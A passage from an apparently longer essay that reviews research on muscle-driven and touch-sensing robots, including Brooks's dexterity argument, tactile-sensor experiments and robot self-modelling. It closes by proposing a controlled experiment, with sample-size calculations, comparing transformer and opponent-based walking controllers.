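Wochner, Schumacher and colleagues (2022) tested in *Learning with Muscles* whether muscles make movement easier to learn. They simulated an arm, a pair of legs and a whole human body, each in two versions. Opposing muscles moved the joints in one version, while the other had an ideal motor at each joint that could produce any force instantly. Both versions had the same rewards and learning methods.

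Simulated bodies with muscles learned precise reaching, squatting and hopping from less data than bodies with motors, and their results varied less between runs, even though muscles required more control signals. Bodies with motors learned to jump high much faster, and did as well or better at hitting a ball and reaching quickly. Some hopping runs with motors also ended up better than the best runs with muscles.

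The difference was clearest when the researchers hung a weight from the hand on a cable, a load that had not been part of training. The muscle-driven arm circled within about 3 centimetres of its target, while the motor-driven arm swung back and forth and became unstable. Both arms coped with a fixed weight of 1.5 kilograms.

This is stronger evidence for opposed muscles than the simulations of Nagarjuna and Karnam, because the comparison system could do the same tasks. The advantage also appeared in tasks that require a steady hold, as Nagarjuna and Karnam's idea of haltability would predict. Wochner and colleagues also gave the motors a controller that acts like a spring and brake, which helped in some cases, though the muscles still did better. But the tasks were simple, and motors with a different controller might match muscles. Wochner and colleagues suggest that engineers could program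 a muscle's response into the low-level controller of an ordinary motor.

Artificial muscles on real robots are also difficult to control. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) lists two obstacles to moving skills from simulation to these robots: the muscles' pull depends on their recent history, and friction along the tendons changes with the robot's pose. It proposes training a neural network to model the muscles, so a body meant to simplify control can need extra learning.

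### Touch and Brooks's argument

Muscles help a robot hold steady, but they cannot replace touch in its fingertips. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that companies such as Figure and Tesla will not give humanoids skilful hands by training them mainly on videos of people working.

Brooks begins his argument with the successes of machine learning. Speech recognition uses filters that telephone engineers developed to keep the parts of the sound a listener needs. The first networks to master image recognition apply the same small detectors across the whole picture, an idea from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models start from pieces of written words. In each case, people already had a way to record the signal, store it and send it to someone else. Brooks writes, "We do not have such a tradition for touch data." He had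 made a similar point in 2019, in a reply to Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson".

Brooks then describes the sense of touch, which video does not record. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she drops and fumbles matches and takes about four times as long. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) forecast that the dexterity of humanoids in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

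The historical argument is weaker than it looks, since today's image transformers have less built-in visual structure than the networks he describes. The match film also supports a more modest claim. The woman lit the match, but she could still feel with the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips.

The most direct test of training on video is *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, February 2026). It trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of first-person video, with estimates of how each person's wrists and fingers moved, and then on robot demonstrations, 100 for most tasks. Using cameras and joint sensors but no touch input, the robot learned to separate one card from a deck, use tongs, unscrew bottle caps and move liquid with a syringe. The average task-completion score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71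 with 20,000, and had not levelled off.

Brooks thought visual data alone could not be enough for dexterity, and this result shows that video can take a robot much further than he suggested. But the same approach did worse on tasks chosen because they need touch. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested EgoScale on 12 such tasks, including moving an egg, opening a lock and screwing in a light bulb. Counting partial progress, EgoScale averaged 35%, while their own system, which had touch sensors in its fingers, averaged 65%. Their system had also trained on 100 extra hours of robot recordings, so touch may not explain the whole difference. Even with touch sensors, it screwed in the light bulb only 35% of the time.

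### What a sense of touch adds

Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) from the Toyota Research Institute made a cleaner comparison in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*. They trained a small transformer on the same demonstrations with and without a wrist camera, and with and without touch pads on the soft gripper's two fingers. The robot always had two other cameras. They ran 60 trials of each version on each task.

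| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch pads | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 21.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Insert a plug | 15.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 21.7% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |

Touch helped most where the fingers hid the contact from the cameras. The robot could place a rigid block in a box mostly by sight, and it succeeded 60% of the time with or without touch. Each pad has 512 sensing points, about half the number of light-touch receptors in a human fingertip, and lacks the variety of those receptors. The study used one robot and trained each version once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

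The transformer could use the pads without a redesign because the researchers converted the readings into pictures and fed them in alongside the camera images. A large pretrained model can be harder to extend. Niu and colleagues found that π0.5 scored 17% on their 12 tasks, but only 6% after they added touch readings to its input.

Their own system handles touch in a separate, faster part of the network. It generates each chunk of movement by denoising, as π0 does, in ten steps. The slow part does the first six using images and the instruction, and the touch part does the last four. The touch part repeats its steps four times during each chunk, with new readings each time, so the robot can loosen its grip on an egg before the next image has been processed.

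Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleTouch*, added a touch module to π0.5 and trained it on only 50 demonstrations per task. During training, the module also had to predict the sensors' next readings. The average success rate on four real tasks was 71.3%, compared with 37.5% for π0.5 without touch. Success at plugging in a USB connector rose from 10% to only 30%.

Researchers have also begun to collect the data that Brooks said was missing. *TouchScale* (2026) provides 500 hours of combined recordings of human vision and touch. *EgoTac* (2026) trains a model to estimate contact and force from ordinary first-person video, which could add touch labels to existing videos. These estimates can be wrong in important cases, because a light grip and a firm one may look the same.

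Touch can be valuable as training data as well as during the task. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), a model with touch sensors taught a model that had only cameras, and the camera-only model's success rate on four real tasks rose from 50% to 72.5%. This result supports Brooks's emphasis on recording touch.

### How a robot learns its own shape

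A body's physics might also help a robot learn its own layout. Nagarjuna and Karnam's simulated joints do this by comparing their movements. They say the method works only in an elastic body, because a fully rigid one moves as one piece.

Ordinary robots have rigid links, but their joints let those links move relative to one another. In 2006, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built a four-legged robot with rigid parts that still learned a model of itself. It found a new gait after they shortened one of its legs. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020) explains that the robot searched for its structure inside a simulator that engineers had built, so it did not learn the model from scratch.

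Later robots needed less help to model their own bodies. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict whether a robot's body occupies a given point in space when its joints are in a given position. The predictions were accurate to about 1% of the robot's workspace. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, by Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), a robot with 12 joints used a single camera on its body to learn how it moves, without being told its shape. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), researchers bent part of a robot arm, so the camera's pictures no longer matched the robot's predictions. Further training on new pictures corrected its model.

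Nagarjuna and Karnam would reply that these robots depend on a central program, whereas each joint in their design works from local signals. The difference is real, but Díaz Ledezma and Haddadin (2023) narrowed it in *Machine Learning Driven Self-Discovery of the Robot Body Morphology*. Using data from an arm, a six-legged robot and a humanoid, they worked out body structure by measuring how much can be learned about one of a robot's internal signals from another. In MIRMI's *How robots learn to recognize themselves*, they describe these signals as the robot's sense of position, movement and effort. A program still has to gather the comparisons in one place, but the comparisons are pairwise, as in Nagarjuna and Karnam's method.

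Rigid links can even make a local method possible. In an arm bolted to a table, the first motor moves every link, the second moves all but the first link, and the last moves only the final one. Each joint could find its place by counting the links that move when it does. Nagarjuna and Karnam's method doesn't use this count because it is based on each joint's strongest partner, and all the links beyond a motor turn together. A robot that walks freely would need a more complicated rule. Their method therefore needs elasticity, but not every method that uses local signals does.

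### A better body with the same network

An engineer can put a transformer on a compliant, touch-sensitive body, and the touch experiments already come close to doing so. They added sensors, data and sometimes a module, but kept attention and backpropagation. Wochner and colleagues likewise trained their muscle-driven bodies with standard methods. These results support building better bodies but give little reason to reject the additive view.

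A rebuilder can object that a pretrained model will not suit every body. Video of people's hands helped EgoScale partly because its robot had a five-fingered hand with 22 independent movements. When EgoScale trained on wrist movements alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too soon. An octopus-like arm might make grasping easier but benefit little from that video. The objection weakens as a body becomes more like a person's, so it is weakest for the humanoids that companies are building.

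The additive view also fits Nagarjuna and Karnam's design better than their contrast with transformers suggests. In their design, every joint must contribute to and use a body-wide broadcast, but they leave open how the broadcast combines the joints' signals. One option they list is "attention-weighted integration", which is close to a transformer's central operation. A body of opposed muscles that shared its signals this way could meet their condition for a network and still use much of the same mathematics as today's models.

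## Experiments that would separate the two answers

Nobody has yet run a transformer and an opponent-based controller on the same robot. Engineers who add bodies to transformers mostly test them on handling objects. For example, *EmbodiedLab* (2026) gives seven general-purpose models the same budget and time limit at a robot laboratory bench. Researchers who rebuild the architecture have tested their systems on other tasks. Monty named household objects, a network with a fly's wiring walked in a simulated fly, and Nagarjuna and Karnam's joints tracked a light. The amount of data ranges from 14 views of each object to a million hours of video.

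Even with matched tasks and budgets, different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as the fly that walked with a worm's nervous system showed. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, therefore argue that a brain model should match the brain's internal activity as well as its behaviour, and differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. The two standards can favour different systems. Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), whose team won both tracks of a 2025 competition on visual foraging, report in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* that a small two-layer network coped best with altered images, while deeper networks came closer to recorded brain activity.

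### The embodied Turing test

A machine passes Alan Turing's 1950 test if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version for artificial animals, which can be robots or simulations. An artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart. The test varies by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel to jump between trees. LeCun and Hawkins, who disagree about what to build, both co-wrote the proposal.

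Zador and colleagues suggested working up from worms and flies to fish, rodents and primates, because biologists have already recorded much of what these animals do. They wrote in 2023 that no AI system was close to passing their test. Simulated bodies have since become much better. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) reviews models of worms, flies, zebrafish, rodents and people.

Making a virtual animal move like a real one has been harder than getting it to complete tasks. An early virtual rat solved its tasks with movements unlike a real rat's. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) trains a system on recordings of real rats and measures how far its generated movements differ from the recorded ones. One component of the system continues a movement and another switches between kinds of movement. With the switching component, the system's random behaviour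 was as varied as the recordings.

Some models also match brain activity. In 2024 Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained an ordinary network to imitate rats, and its activations resembled recordings from two movement areas of the rat brain. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025) reports that a virtual zebrafish, driven to explore by its own world model, predicted natural behaviour and whole-brain activity.

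Passing the test would not separate the two views, because a transformer could learn to move like a rat from enough recordings of rats. A robot could also wash dishes perfectly and still fail the rat's test. The comparison is more informative when it also controls what each side learns from. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) compares newborn chicks raised in controlled chambers with artificial agents raised in video-game copies of those chambers. Both have the same experience after birth, so any remaining difference must come from the body, the learning rule or what the chick inherited.

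### Four falsifiers

Nagarjuna and Karnam list ten rival accounts, each with a measurement meant to separate it from their own. Four of these accounts concern kinds of machine. The entry on language models follows from definitions, so the table below replaces it with a version that an experiment could contradict.

| Rival | Result that would count against the rival | Result that would count against Nagarjuna and Karnam |
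|---|---|---|
| Language models | A robot with opposed muscles adapts in use in ways that a transformer-driven robot cannot match | A transformer-driven robot with ordinary motors adapts as well and keeps what it learned as long |
| Learned world models | Extra movable joints help a robot detect outside changes, while extra cameras or data do not | Extra cameras or data help without any new joints |
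| Robots that model their own shape with a central program | The program fails on an elastic body whose joints can work out the layout locally | The joints of a rigid body work out its layout from local signals |
| Robots that map a room | Robots with the same sensors but different limbs form different models of one room | Their models agree once converted to the same coordinates |

The row on world models needs a task that is fair to both kinds of system. Nagarjuna and Karnam's ratio of outside to self-caused surprise hardly applies to a fixed camera, which doesn't move. A fairer test would be whether each system notices that a cup has shifted by a few millimetres while the robot's arm is moving.

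The row on self-modelling has little bearing on the additive view, because engineers could keep using a central program even if local signals worked only in elastic bodies.

The mapping experiment is the easiest to run, but it can't distinguish opposed muscles from a transformer. The activations of LocoFormer, a transformer, also differed depending on the body it was controlling, so two transformer-driven robots might form different models of the same room. That result would be evidence only against maps that are the same for every robot.

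### The closest existing comparison

The best attempt so far to vary the muscles and keep everything else the same uses a simulated rat. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the rat 38 driven joint movements and a controller modelled on mammalian spinal circuits. For each leg, the controller has a bending unit and a straightening unit that inhibit each other. The team trained the controller to stand still and to walk or run at five speeds, and connected it to the body in four ways.

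In one version the controller sets each joint's turning force directly. In another it sets a target angle, and in a third both the target and the stiffness. The fourth version imitates a pair of opposed muscles:

τ = a_e k_e (q_e − q) + a_f k_f (q_f − q)

τ is the turning force and q is the joint's angle. The extensor, with activation a_e, pulls towards the angle q_e with strength k_e, and the flexor, with activation a_f, pulls towards q_f with strength k_f. Suppose both strengths are 1, q_e is 1 radian and q_f is −1 radian. Activations of 0.6 and 0.2 then hold the joint at (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5 radians with a stiffness of 0.8. Halving both activations halves the stiffness but leaves the angle at 0.5.

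The version with opposed muscles kept closest to the target speed and scored highest, above even the version that could set angle and stiffness separately. Direct control of force scored lowest. However, the controller already has a flexor and an extensor unit for each leg, which suits the muscle version, and the four might rank differently with another network. As with Wochner and colleagues' simulated muscles, an ordinary motor might produce the same effect.

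Bhattasali and colleagues also trained standard networks to control the rat. The spinal controller's score was comparable or higher, and it moved more naturally. Bhattasali, Pattabiraman and colleagues had earlier matched a standard network's final performance on a simpler four-legged body, using less data and far fewer weights (*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Quadruped Locomotion*, 2024). Both studies covered only locomotion and used simple networks for comparison, not transformers.

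### A fair comparison

A direct test could also start with walking, because both kinds of controller can already do it. Engineers could build a four-legged robot with two motors at each joint, one pulling a cable to bend the joint and the other pulling a separate cable to straighten it. Springs in the cables would make the body elastic, and replacing them with stiff links would make it rigid without changing the weight, cameras or other sensors.

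One controller is a transformer like LocoFormer, which commands every motor directly. In the second, each joint balances its own pair of cables and coordinates with the other joints by exchanging signals. Putting each controller on each of the two bodies gives four combinations.

All four get the same reward, the same hours of simulated and real practice, and the same limit on electricity for training. Every trial starts with the same battery charge, which has to power both the motors and the computer. The comparison therefore includes the energy the opponent-based controller uses to tense both sides of a joint and the energy the transformer uses for its calculations. Nagarjuna and Karnam suggest that opposed structure should save energy compared with an unstructured system, but they have not measured this.

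People would dispute the limit on training, since the main strength of transformers is that they improve with more of it. The engineers could repeat the test in simulation with 10 and 100 times as much training. If the transformer catches up, the result fits the pattern Sutton described in "The Bitter Lesson". If the gap stays the same, the structure provides something that more training does not.

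Separate teams should tune the two controllers, and a third team should choose the tests and keep them secret. The robot then gets three scores:

- **New tasks.** It has to cross surfaces and do jobs that were not in its training, such as walking on a tilting plank or dragging a sledge.
- **A changed body.** The testers lock a knee, allow one minute of practice and send the robot over a course.
- **Retention.** They unlock the knee, train the robot on other changes for a month, then lock the same knee again and count only its first attempt.

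Neither controller is ready for the retention test. LocoFormer's memory lasts about 18 seconds. Nagarjuna and Karnam expect joints that often work together to develop stronger links, which could store a gait, but they have not built this mechanism.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose one controller succeeds 60% of the time and the other 75%. The number of trials each needs is

n = [z_a √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_b √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

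where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, 0.675. The value z_a = 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The value z_b = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is (1.298 + 0.550)² / 0.0225, or about 152 trials per arm. With ten trials per arm, a common number in robotics, the experiment would detect the difference only about one time in ten.

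Four combinations and three scores require 4 × 3 × 152 = 1,824 trials, well below the 6,000 or so that Google's team ran for RT-2. This assumes that the trials are independent, but two copies of a network trained the same way can differ by chance. If each copy runs 19 trials, and results from the same copy have a correlation of 0.05, the number of trials needed rises by a factor of 1 + 18 × 0.05 = 1.9, to 289 per arm, which means training 16 copies of each.

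Some conclusions need even more trials. Nagarjuna and Karnam's position implies that opposition and elasticity work together, so the opponent-based controller should gain more from the elastic body than the transformer does. If that controller succeeded 75% of the time on the elastic body and the other three combinations succeeded 60% of the time, confirming the pattern would take about 317 independent trials per combination. Failing to find a difference between two controllers doesn't show that they are equally good. Showing that their success rates are within 15 percentage points of each other takes about 170 trials per controller.

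| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The transformer does as well or better on all three scores, on both bodies | Adding a body |
| Both controllers improve by the same amount on the elastic body | Adding a better body and keeping the transformer |
| The opponent-based controller wins on both bodies, and its lead survives larger training budgets | Rebuilding the controller |
| The opponent-based controller wins only on the elastic body | Rebuilding the body and controller together |
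| The transformer wins on new tasks, and the opponent-based controller on a changed body and retention | A hybrid |

The last result would justify building a hybrid, with a transformer choosing what to do and an opponent-based controller moving the legs. The hybrid would then have to beat both other systems under the same limits. A win for the opponent-based controller at walking would leave open whether the design could learn to handle objects or follow instructions.

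### Whether a hybrid dissolves the question

Many engineers already expect some kind of hybrid. Fellous and colleagues foresee robots that use deep learning at the upper levels, which need flexibility, and more predictable conventional controllers at the lower ones. They add that vision-language-action models are "not a silver bullet" because they work in turns, while a body has to act continuously. Bhattasali and colleagues suggest putting a higher-level controller above their rat's spinal circuit so the rat could navigate and look for food. Helix already has a slow network above a fast one, though the fast one isn't built on opposed pairs.

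If a hybrid performed best, the dispute about physical skill would become a practical question of which part should do what. Engineers who favour adding a body could count the hybrid's lower half as part of that body, while those who favour rebuilding the architecture could credit it with making the robot competent.

By Nagarjuna and Karnam's standards, the answer depends on how the transformer and the body are connected. They write that an opponent pair becomes a servo when its target comes from outside, and that "nothing about it is alive". A transformer that only sends target angles would therefore leave the robot with sophisticated servos. But they also accept that the brain sets posture targets for the muscles to carry out, as long as the brain is part of the same loop. To meet that condition, the transformer would have to receive the state of every joint and be affected by it.

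One experiment proposed for animals could also be run on robots. If the nervous system integrates the body's signals without commanding the body, silencing an integrating region should disrupt coordination but leave each joint able to balance itself. If the region commands the body, the skill itself should disappear. In a hybrid robot, engineers could switch off the transformer mid-step. Legs that still braced against a push would have some competence of their own, but many conventional robots with a separate balance controller would also pass this test.

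A hybrid also leaves open the question of grounded meaning, because everything its transformer has learned about how heavy things are could still have come from text. Engineers could test whether the body adds anything by having two identical hybrids lift and carry objects for a month. This experience would change the transformer's weights in the first hybrid, but a barrier like the one Physical Intelligence uses would prevent that in the second. Both would then answer written questions about objects that neither had handled, such as which of two loaded trays would tip first. A better score for the first would be evidence that acting had improved its understanding. Equal scores would fit Chalmers's view that a body adds little when the same information is available in words.
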